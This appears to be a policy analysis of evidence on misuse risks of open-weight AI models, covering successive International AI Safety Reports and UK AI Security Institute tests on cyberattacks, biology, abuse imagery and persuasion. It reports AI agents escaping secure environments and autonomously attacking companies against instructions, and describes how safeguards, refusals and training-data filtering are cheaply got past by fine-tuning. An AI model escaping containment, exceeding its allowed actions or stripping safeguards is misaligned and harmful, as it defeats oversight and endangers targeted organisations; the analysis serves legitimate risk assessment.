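The experts cited three documents from 2024 to support the consensus that assessors should judge openness by its marginal risk: a report by the NTIA, a paper with eighteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment and a paper from the British think tank Demos. Elizabeth Seger, a member of the safety report's writing group, was an author of both think-tank papers. The group also included Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, whose paper had set out a framework for assessing marginal risk. Because of this overlap, the consensus may be narrower than the word suggests, though that does not make the test a bad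 one.

The test is also hard to apply. The NTIA called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", and Bengio's group acknowledged that most research does not evaluate the marginal risk of open models.

They illustrated the test with two harms. Biological weapons were their example of a risk that AI had not noticeably increased. Early studies had found that people with internet access but no AI obtained weapons-related information at similar rates to people who also had a chatbot from 2023. For a risk that open release had increased, the experts used sexual imagery. They wrote that several studies had shown a significant increase in child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images "due to the open release" of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

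The section covers the other harms only briefly. Its list of possible misuses gives a few words each to the discovery of new chemical weapons, cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes and political fake news. Fraud does not appear. The argument about open release therefore relies no more on biological weapons than on the other harms, and the section's evidence about biological weapons points towards a low marginal risk.

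The experts had already noticed that many small marginal risks can add up to a large increase in risk, a problem Bengio and colleagues raised again in 2026. They thought companies or regulators should first set a level of risk they would tolerate, but did not propose one. They added that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. In an example from their biology chapter, the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders had missed many hazardous designs made with specialised AI tools, but researchers found that an updated version could detect about 97% of them.

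### The evidence on abuse imagery and other fake content

The report also has a separate chapter on each kind of misuse, and the one on fake content gives limited support to the claim about Stable Diffusion. The experts wrote that reports of harm were common but that reliable statistics on its frequency and impact were lacking. The chapter gives no count of AI-made abuse images and does not discuss open weights.

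The report's main evidence on harm to children comes from two studies. In late 2023, academic researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open dataset that developers had used to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In a British survey, 17% of the adults who said they had recently seen sexual deepfakes thought some of them showed minors. That figure relies on respondents' guesses about age, and it doesn't measure how much of this material exists or which tools produced it. The report also describes a newer problem of pupils using easily downloadable "nudify" apps to make naked pictures of their classmates, mostly girls.

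A 2019 study found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that the five most popular websites for them targeted only women. Deepfake pornography was therefore already a problem before Stable Diffusion's release in 2022, and a full assessment of marginal risk would have to subtract what older tools could do. The Internet Watch Foundation's evidence to the Lords is strong evidence that offenders use downloadable software, but it is much less certain how much abuse imagery open release has added.

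Technical fixes for deepfakes offer limited help. In one experiment, warning labels raised the share of people who detected a deepfake video from 10.7% to 21.6%. Even perfect detection might do little for victims of sexual deepfakes, because damage to their reputation and relationships can persist after everyone knows the images are fake.

### Disinformation and cyberattack

The experts had somewhat more evidence on disinformation than in May 2024. In one experiment, people judged AI-written fake news to be about 20% less accurate than human-written fake news, but shared both at about the same rate, roughly 12%. This suggests that a story does not have to be very convincing to spread, but it does not show that the story changes anyone's vote. Of 99 studies of fake news in a systematic review, only eight had tried to measure its direct effects, and these generally found that a small number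 of people consumed most of it.

AI's cyber abilities had clearly improved. OpenAI's o1 model detected 79% of the vulnerabilities in tasks from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by American government research agencies. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, detected 21%. Google had also used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before anyone is known to have exploited it. But on another set of exercises, models working without guidance could not solve any task that took the best human teams more than 11 minutes. State-sponsored hackers were reportedly using AI for supporting work such as translation and research.

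Closed models achieved the best results in these tests, so the results show what open models might do later rather than what they could do at the time. The chapter also became outdated quickly. Ten months after its publication, Anthropic disclosed the campaign in which Claude did most of the work of attacking real organisations.

The experts thought that AI would favour attackers only under certain conditions, for instance if attackers had access to the best systems and some defenders did not. They gave the example of hospitals, which have small security budgets and old, complicated networks.

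### Model-written and expert-written plans

The full edition reports OpenAI's own tests of o1, in which expert evaluators compared the model's plans for producing biological weapons with plans written by people who had a relevant PhD. The evaluators rated the model's plan better 72% of the time, and its answers included details they could not find online. In a similar comparison of laboratory instructions, evaluators preferred o1's version 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4.

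OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and raised the model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". It still rated the model low-risk for cyber offence.

These results show that o1 could write a good plan, but not that someone could carry it out. OpenAI did not test whether the model helped novices, and nobody had published a test of how well novices perform laboratory work with a model's help. The model often left out essential safety information, which could endanger anyone who followed its instructions. The experts stressed that a successful attack would still need considerable skill and materials. They added that outsiders are limited in what they can check, because governments classify much of the relevant evidence and international treaties restrict some experiments.

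The biology chapter discusses openness more than the other misuse chapters do. It focuses on the risks of specialised models, which are often open-weight and need less computing power than leading chatbots. Some developers had left dangerous viral data out of training, but other researchers later fine-tuned the models on it. Those researchers had beneficial purposes, but their work shows that leaving out data is not a lasting safeguard once a model is public. The experts warned that if someone discovered a dangerous ability in a tool that was already available, there might be little anyone could do.

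### What changed between the editions

| Harm | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Relatively well documented | Well established, including abuse imagery, but without reliable statistics |
| Disinformation | Cheap and convincing, with a disputed effect | Still disputed, with more evidence on how people share it |
| Cyberattack | Basic tasks only | Tasks of low and medium complexity |
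| Biological weapons | No strong evidence of a current risk | Some evidence of help with planning, mainly for experts |

The judgement on biological weapons changed most, largely because of one company's tests of one closed model. The full edition also covers chemical weapons, which the experts had left out in May.

They still disagreed about how soon the gravest dangers might arrive. Some thought that risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks were decades away, while others expected that AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. In the interim edition, they had attributed such differences to differing expectations about how fast AI would advance and how well society would respond. Neither edition identifies which experts held each view or how many did.

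The first editions of the International AI Safety Report accepted that governments with different priorities would reach different conclusions about open release. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may prove unnecessary but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. This dilemma is sharper for open-weight models, because a developer who waits can still publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published.

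The experts considered only evidence published before 5 December 2024, and AI advanced further before the report came out. In a last-minute note, Bengio wrote that OpenAI's new o3 model had far outperformed its predecessors on difficult tests of programming and scientific reasoning. He mentioned DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that such reasoning was becoming cheaper to run. He did not mention that R1's weights were open, which meant that anyone could now download and keep a capable reasoning model.

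## The International AI Safety Report of 2026

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report went out of date quickly, so Bengio's group began publishing short "key updates" between editions. The first came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. It describes far more real misuse of AI in cyberattacks than the 2025 edition did, and more concern about biological weapons, but the evidence on biological weapons still comes from tests, mostly of closed models.

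No further update seems to have appeared since. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November paper, still cites the February edition. Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel that released a preliminary report on AI on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so it is a separate and broader assessment.

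### Which governments took part

Bengio and colleagues state that 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of the advisory panel. The countries include the UK, China, India, France, Germany and Japan. The United States is not among them. It had supported the 2025 edition, but Bengio confirmed that it declined to support this one. Taking part committed governments to little, because the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy.

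The American absence probably matters more for diplomacy than for the text. Many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed a draft. The absence of several Chinese developers from the list of industry reviewers may matter more for open-weight models. The report calls Chinese developers "particularly important providers" of these models and singles out DeepSeek and Alibaba, but neither is on the list. Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reviewed the 2025 edition, is not on it either.

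The new edition is also narrower, covering only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy and copyright. It still covers abuse imagery, although offenders often make it with image generators well behind the frontier.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. Their chart of an index combining 39 benchmarks shows a gap of about a year. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first such release since GPT-2 in 2019. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks alone, which suggests that a year now overstates the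 gap for at least some skills.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives governments some warning. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability, they have roughly the length of that gap, less than a year, to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. That is a short time to pass a law or stockpile a vaccine.

### Which safeguards survive release

A developer's filters and account bans do not apply to downloaded copies of a model. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report*, people share models on dark-web forums, and researchers have found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

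Tracing misuse is hard for similar reasons. A developer can hide an identifying pattern in a model's weights, and researchers are learning to tell whether one model is a modified copy of another. But further changes to the model can defeat some of these methods, and even when they work, they identify the model and not the person who used it.

The most promising safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge must then teach it, which takes suitable data and more effort than removing the model's refusals. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge the model already has, is much weaker. The second key update cites studies that reversed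 it with fewer than 100 training examples.

Filtering data also has drawbacks. It seems to work better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour such as writing offensive text. Developers can miss harmful documents in a very large dataset and may remove useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. OpenAI used some of the newer protective techniques in its gpt-oss models, then tested them by fine-tuning the models for harm. It reported that they stayed below its threshold for "high" capability. This is encouraging, but it is one company's test of its own models, and outsiders will keep trying to make the models harmful for as long as copies exist.

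A developer can also take precautions before general release, such as giving auditors full access or making the model available to gradually larger groups. Both can reveal a serious flaw while the developer can still withdraw the model.

The experts added that people in poorer regions may be shut out of AI development without open weights. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that "responsible openness" is essential for his country and the Global South. For models too weak to be dangerous, the experts thought the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. They left open whether governments should hold open-weight models to stricter rules than closed ones or exempt them from some rules.

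### Abuse imagery and fake content

The strongest statement about harm from open-weight models is in the November update from Bengio's group, which reports that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is observed misuse, and it depends directly on published weights, since a company running a closed generator could have blocked the requests. The update does not give the number of images offenders made this way.

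The February edition does not repeat the statement in its section on fake content, but it has better figures for adults. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2%, or about 350 people, said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Some victims will not know that such images exist, and the survey does not show which tools people used. Reports of AI-generated content in an OECD database of AI incidents have also risen significantly since 2021, but such a count can rise because people report more.

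In tests, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. After five minutes of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, people judged its text to be human 77% of the time. Detection software performs about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on standard test sets. Fraudsters already use such fakes, and in documented cases company executives have authorised transfers of millions to impostors.

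Removing sexual content from an image generator's training data makes it harder to use the generator to produce intimate images of real people. This could limit the misuse of future generators even after their release, but it doesn't affect those that offenders have already downloaded.

### Influence operations

The experiments on persuasion are now large, and several compare AI directly with people. Each measured how far participants' views moved, in percentage points.

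| Subject | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues, written text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues, conversation | 76,977 | 12 | Not measured |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

The propaganda study compared AI with real covert propaganda, so AI came close to matching the work of professionals. The largest study found that a model trained with ten times as much computing power was only about 1.8 points more persuasive. A propagandist using an open-weight model a year behind the frontier would therefore probably lose very little persuasiveness.

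There is much less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people had widely shared the material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Reaching an audience is difficult, and Bengio and colleagues point out that people outside an experiment also hear competing views. However, both findings could be underestimates, because AI-written text is hard to recognise and a company cannot investigate what people do with models on their own computers.

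### Cyberattacks in the real world

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 cited reports of state-backed hackers using AI for supporting work such as translation. The 2026 report found "strong evidence" that both criminals and state-backed groups were actively using AI in their operations. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware to people with little skill. State-linked groups used models to study newly disclosed vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. The report also cited the hacking campaign using Claude that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

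It is less clear how much harm AI has added. Security companies reported a 32% rise in attacks on people's accounts and identities in the first half of 2025, and an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations over a year. The experts thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. They judged its contribution to the theft of data and passwords to be limited and probably secondary to other causes. Some of the recorded increase in attacks may reflect better detection.

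Much of the evidence in these reports comes from AI companies that caught attackers using the companies' closed models. An attacker with a capable open-weight model can work entirely offline, where no AI company can detect the misuse. The evidence therefore shows that determined groups can misuse closed models, but it cannot show how often attackers use open-weight ones.

One kind of experimental malware contacts an AI service while it runs and has the service write code that evades antivirus software. The company behind the service can disable the malware by closing the attacker's account. Attackers could avoid this by embedding a model in the malware, but they would need the model's weights. In early 2026, capable models were still too large to embed this way.

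### Cyberattacks in tests

In the report's best-known test result, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition, the AI Cyber Challenge. The executive summary describes these vulnerabilities as "present in real software", but the chapter on cyberattacks explains that the organisers had planted them. The first key update of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that the system patched 61% of the planted flaws, in a contest covering 54 million lines of code. The result is still impressive, and patching helps defenders. The opening summary of the cyberattacks chapter ranks the agent in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams, but this may refer to a different contest, since all the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used AI systems.

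One AI system placed in the top 3% in a hacking competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. During long attacks, AI systems lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The International AI Safety Report therefore concluded that people still had to guide attacks, and that nobody had reported a real-world attack carried out entirely by an AI system.

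That conclusion was out of date within six months. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Bengio said on 23 September that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" against their instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

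These agents ran on models under their developers' control, so the attacks did not involve open-weight misuse. But they show that AI systems no longer need a person to direct each stage of an attack. If open models keep trailing closed ones by months, people will be able to download models with similar abilities fairly soon.

### Why developers added biological safeguards

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protection against biological and chemical misuse, such as stronger filters on requests and answers. OpenAI and Anthropic added the protection because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice make a weapon, though they had no definitive proof that the models could. Google DeepMind acted after one of its models triggered an early warning in the company's safety framework.

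Test results had become more worrying. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, which suggests that models can supply some practical knowledge that people usually gain only from experience. Earlier studies of uplift had mostly found small or statistically insignificant effects, but many had few participants and used models that soon became outdated. A newer Anthropic study found that people with AI did substantially better on stand-in tasks related to acquiring a weapon than people with only the internet.

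The models in Anthropic's study ran without the relevant safeguards, much like an open-weight model after someone has trained its refusals away. This makes the study more relevant to open release than a test of a chatbot with safeguards would be. But it measured uplift relative to using the internet alone. An assessor judging the marginal risk of a new open-weight model would also have to compare it with models people can already download.

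It remains uncertain how much any of this increases the real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for a novice. Because the law limits such research, tests also use harmless substitutes, which may overstate or understate the risk. The biology section describes no actual attack in which someone used AI.

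Precaution is easier with a closed model. Anthropic can remove its filters if they prove unnecessary or strengthen them if they prove too weak. A developer of open-weight models has to take precautions before release, mainly by filtering the training data or keeping the weights private. This has become more urgent, because if leading closed models reached the level that prompted these safeguards in 2025, and open ones trail by less than a year, some open models may well have reached it during 2026. That is only an inference, since the one-year estimate is for general ability and a developer may have filtered out biological data.

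### Biological design tools that are already open

Safeguards on chatbots do not cover specialised biological tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls these tools "a different threat surface" from language models. A chatbot mainly explains and combines knowledge, so the worry is that it could help a novice. Biological design tools can propose new proteins or predict how a virus might change, and until recently they were most useful to people with training. This difference is shrinking as developers add chat interfaces to the tools, though there is little research on how much the interfaces help novices.

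Most of these tools are open-weight. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Webster and colleagues, which found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The 23% figure matches the Global Risk Index, which RAND, a research organisation, made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the underlying counts. The index rated 13 of 57 leading tools "Red", its highest level of concern, and 15 "Amber", which called for case-by-case follow-up. On these counts, the 61.5% that were fully open source would be eight Red tools, or about 14% of all 57.

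Although there are only eight such tools, even one could matter a great deal, and nobody can withdraw a tool that is fully open. Bengio and colleagues write that the high ratings reflected accessibility as well as dangerous capabilities. An open tool was therefore more likely to be rated Red, so the 61.5% does not show that the most capable tools are unusually open.

A separate survey cited in the report found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. Many of the others may not need them, since a tool that classifies harmless cells is of little use to a terrorist. The report's figures from the two studies don't show how many of the eight open Red tools have effective safeguards, which would be more useful to know.

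Some developers let only selected researchers use a tool, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. Tools that are already public require other defences, which work whether an attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and health services can watch for unusual outbreaks. Better ventilation and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs would also help, including against natural epidemics.

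Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that drug companies already restrict access to many of their tools and data, so open tools from universities and research institutes are more concerning. But biologists share their data to make discoveries and save lives, and restrictions on new tools could slow them down. One proposal in the article is to let only legitimate scientists use the datasets most open to misuse and leave the rest public. Restrictions would have to be in place before publication, for both data and model weights.

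### How the balance moved from 2025

Observed harm changed most in cyberattacks, where AI went from supporting hackers' work to doing most of the work in some campaigns. Tested ability changed most in biology. In January 2025 the evidence was mainly about AI helping experts to plan. A year later, three leading companies were taking precautions, two of them explicitly because they could not rule out that AI would help novices. Influence operations changed less. The experimental evidence grew stronger, but the evidence of real effects stayed weak. Abuse imagery was already an observed harm in 2025, and there are still no reliable statistics on it.

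The 2025 report illustrated the marginal risk of open release with two examples: biological weapons, where AI had not noticeably increased the risk, and sexual imagery, where open release had. The 2026 section on open-weight models drops both and argues more generally that published weights can worsen all the kinds of misuse covered elsewhere in the report. Dropping the biology example is reasonable, since it relied on chatbots from 2023. But dropping the imagery example removes the clearest evidence of harm from the section where policymakers would look for it.

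Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they come close when they write that anyone who publishes weights should first assess the risks, to prevent a catastrophe, and that the tests should allow for people removing the safeguards. By November 2025, 12 companies had published or announced frameworks for testing and controlling their most capable models. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list of these companies in the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report*. The frameworks focus mainly on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI, so most would not require a company to check whether its image generator could produce child sexual abuse material.

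## What the UK AI Security Institute has measured in open models

The British papers of 2023 and the Lords report of 2024 relied mostly on expert opinion about AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models, and by December 2025 it had studied more than 30 of the most advanced. Its firmest results on open-weight models concern cyberattacks. It has measured how well one biology safeguard survives the release of a model's weights, but it has published no separate results on what open language models can do in biology. It has also published no measurements for abuse imagery, the harm most clearly connected to open models.

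### The new name and the list of harms

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its first technical results (AISI, 2024) covered models' abilities in cyberattack, chemistry, biology and autonomous action, and the strength of their safeguards. In May 2025, AISI's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

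Crime is the clearest addition to the agenda, which describes joint work on it with the Home Office and law enforcement. None of the blog posts AISI published before its change of name was mainly about crime. The addition brought the institute closer to Annex B, in which the UK government had put digital crime first. The agenda still covers biology and cyberattack.

The agenda also mentions combating child sexual abuse material from proprietary and open-source models as an "emerging area" outside the six. The institute's priorities may explain why this was only an area to explore. AISI looks for severe and widespread harm or threats to national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse. Abuse imagery causes severe harm, but producing it does not require the most advanced AI.

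In one of the institute's early tests of criminal misuse, researchers sent models a large set of questions about committing crimes and recorded whether each answer was substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The results are useful for a closed model, whose developer can improve the refusals, but much less informative for an open-weight model. Someone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so these models need different tests that measure how much they can do once the refusals are gone.

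### The biology and cyber results of December 2025

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains the institute's main results on ability. It covers language models that came out between 2022 and October 2025.

| Test | Comparison | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% | Up to 60% higher than the experts, or about 61% |
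| Troubleshooting laboratory experiments | Human experts, who scored 44% | Almost 90% higher, or a little over 80% |
| Writing a workable protocol (the instructions for an experiment) in virology | Non-experts with only the internet | Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of success |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Models from late 2023, which succeeded less than 9% of the time | 50% success on average |

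The protocol result is the most relevant to misuse, because it measures what a non-expert gains from a model compared with the internet alone. The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. If 20 in 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54 in 100 would succeed with AI. The institute's margin of error, from 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds, would put the number succeeding with AI between 41 and 66 in 100.

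The institute had laboratory staff try out some of the AI-written protocols, which proved feasible. It also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This goes further than the evidence available for the International AI Safety Report in January 2025, but the institute published no figures for it and no comparison with novices who worked without a model. Heavier use may also have gone with success because keener participants both asked more questions and took more care. The models could not complete a common genetic engineering design task from start to finish.

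The cyber tests compare models with earlier models. The only comparison with human experts is in the difficulty ratings, which reflect the experience a person would need. In 2025 the institute tested the first model to complete a task that usually requires more than ten years' experience. Models did worse in a simulated company network, where an attack has many stages. Of the first three stages, they increasingly completed the easiest but seldom the other two.

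The UK AI Security Institute did not name the models in these results. It later stated that the most capable models in its cyber tests had always been closed, so the best cyber results in the table come from closed models. It has not said this about biology. The best biology results very probably come from closed models too, since closed models led on general tests throughout the period, but this is an assumption.

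### From closed models to open ones

A result from a closed model matters for open release only if open models later reach the same level. The UK AI Security Institute's chapter on open-source models uses other organisations' data to estimate how long this takes. The estimated lag is four months on an index of popular benchmarks and at most eight months on software tasks of increasing length. The institute suggested that the two estimates may differ because developers of open models tune them for the popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks.

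These figures allow a rough estimate of when one biology capability could have reached open models. In mid-2025 a model outperformed human experts for the first time at troubleshooting laboratory work from photographs. Photographs matter because a novice may not be able to describe what has gone wrong. If the model was closed and open ones trailed it by four to eight months, a model with the same ability could have become available to download between about October 2025 and February 2026.

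More recent data support the early end of that range. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI calculated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months.

Nobody measured these lags in biology, which weakens the argument. When the institute published its own cyber figures in 2026, it warned against using them to judge other abilities. But a longer lag would hardly change the conclusion by now. Even if open models trailed by sixteen months in biology, twice the institute's upper figure, they would have matched the mid-2025 result by October 2026. Filtering of the training data is a better reason for doubt, because it could leave an open model as good as a closed one at programming but much weaker in virology.

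AISI could settle this by giving its biology questions to a leading open model. The posts it had listed by late October 2026 include no such test of an open language model. AISI keeps most of its dual-use science work confidential, so it may have run one privately.

### Open models on cyber tasks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute has directly tested the cyberattack capabilities of open models. In July 2026 it reported on two, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had trailed closed ones by six to ten months in the institute's internal tests.

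The institute also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it came out. Open models therefore lagged further on the long attack than on the short tasks, much as they had in the general data of 2025. The institute treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations of this kind than short tasks.

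A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were some of the biggest jumps in ability the institute had seen. GLM-5.2, released two months later, did not match them. Its lag was counted as four months because it equalled a closed model from February.

In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by the end of the month. According to CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack was running their own code on the target, which the leading models achieved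 for 20 of the flaws on average and Kimi K3 for none.

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5, which the institute tested in April, was only the second model of any kind to complete one of its simulated attacks. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty, so the test does not show that the model could get through a well-run company's defences.

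An average also matters less to an attacker who can afford many attempts. At advertised prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition will not help with a step the model can never do. Refusals made little difference, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and V4-Pro refused only occasionally.

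### Safeguards on closed models

The marginal risk of an open model with a dangerous ability depends on how easily people can get the same help from a closed one. The institute's tests of safeguards are relevant to this, although it did not present them that way.

The UK AI Security Institute has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the effort required varies greatly. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. A novice would probably need far longer. Safeguards against other kinds of harmful request were often much weaker. More capable models did not reliably have better safeguards, because protection depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into it.

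Open-weight models offer little resistance to misuse on any subject. The difference between open and closed models is therefore widest in biology, where some closed models are now hard to misuse, and narrower for most other requests. This difference is a stronger argument for caution about biology than the test scores alone. If a closed model has strong safeguards, publishing the weights of a model with equal knowledge of virology gives a malicious novice help that was previously difficult to get. Each improvement in closed models' safeguards also raises the marginal risk of open release, even if the open models stay the same.

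### Filtering biology out of the training data

The Lords committee had asked the UK AI Security Institute to find ways of tracking models after release and to review how far it is safe to publish weights. The institute covered part of this in August 2025. It considered model-tracing methods useful despite their weaknesses, as fingerprinting is in criminal investigations. It judged full-access audits before release and training-data filtering to be among the most important measures for open-weight models.

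The institute studied the filtering of training data with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch with the same design and amount of text. They trained one on the unfiltered collection and removed documents that seemed to concern hazardous biology before training the others. The strictest filter, a list of keywords, removed 8–9% of the documents, including a good deal of harmless science. A second version had another AI model review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

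The team measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test whose questions cover biology related to weapons but are harmless in themselves. A model that always picked the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

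O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training, a result Bengio's group cited in 2026. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge, so filtering should also survive fine-tuning by users who mean no harm.

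The experiment was limited to small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and it tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to use them. A filtered model could still use hazardous information it was given, for instance from a web search. The team pointed out that a person who can find a document can also read it, but a novice might still need the model to explain it. No combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

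The low cost of reversing the safeguard is a more serious problem. Ten times as much effort is not a great obstacle if the original effort was a few minutes' work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the 2025 safeguard would now cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien's team had expected the text to be the main barrier, since the makers of the multiple-choice test spent more than $200,000 creating it and related datasets.

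Maiwald's team, which included several AISI researchers, also tried filtering on specialised protein models, a kind of biological design tool. Removing data on viruses made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect grew with model size. But restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The tests measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The team withheld its models to limit misuse. It concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard, and that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

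The 2026 results also affect the estimate about open models and biology, because filtering virology out of a leading open model's training data would keep the knowledge from a casual user but probably not from a determined and competent one. Undoing the filter took more resources in larger models, so filtering may protect very large models better, though nobody has shown this at the scale of a leading language model.

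### Why biology may be the easiest case

The institute has named hacking as a subject that developers could filter from training data, but it has so far published filtering experiments only on weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter cut a model's accuracy above random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge, and preserved its useful abilities.

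Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. Hacking probably falls between the two. A few techniques are specialised, but most of the skill is ordinary programming, and companies also need to find flaws in order to fix them. A filter strict enough to prevent attacks might ruin the model as a programming assistant. The good results for biology are therefore weak evidence that filtering could make open models safe in general.

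Filtering looks even less promising against influence operations, because persuasion takes little specialist knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute found that small open models trained specifically to persuade could rival larger, more expensive models at changing people's political views. In a separate experiment, however, people who researched political issues with AI ended up no more misinformed than people who used a search engine.

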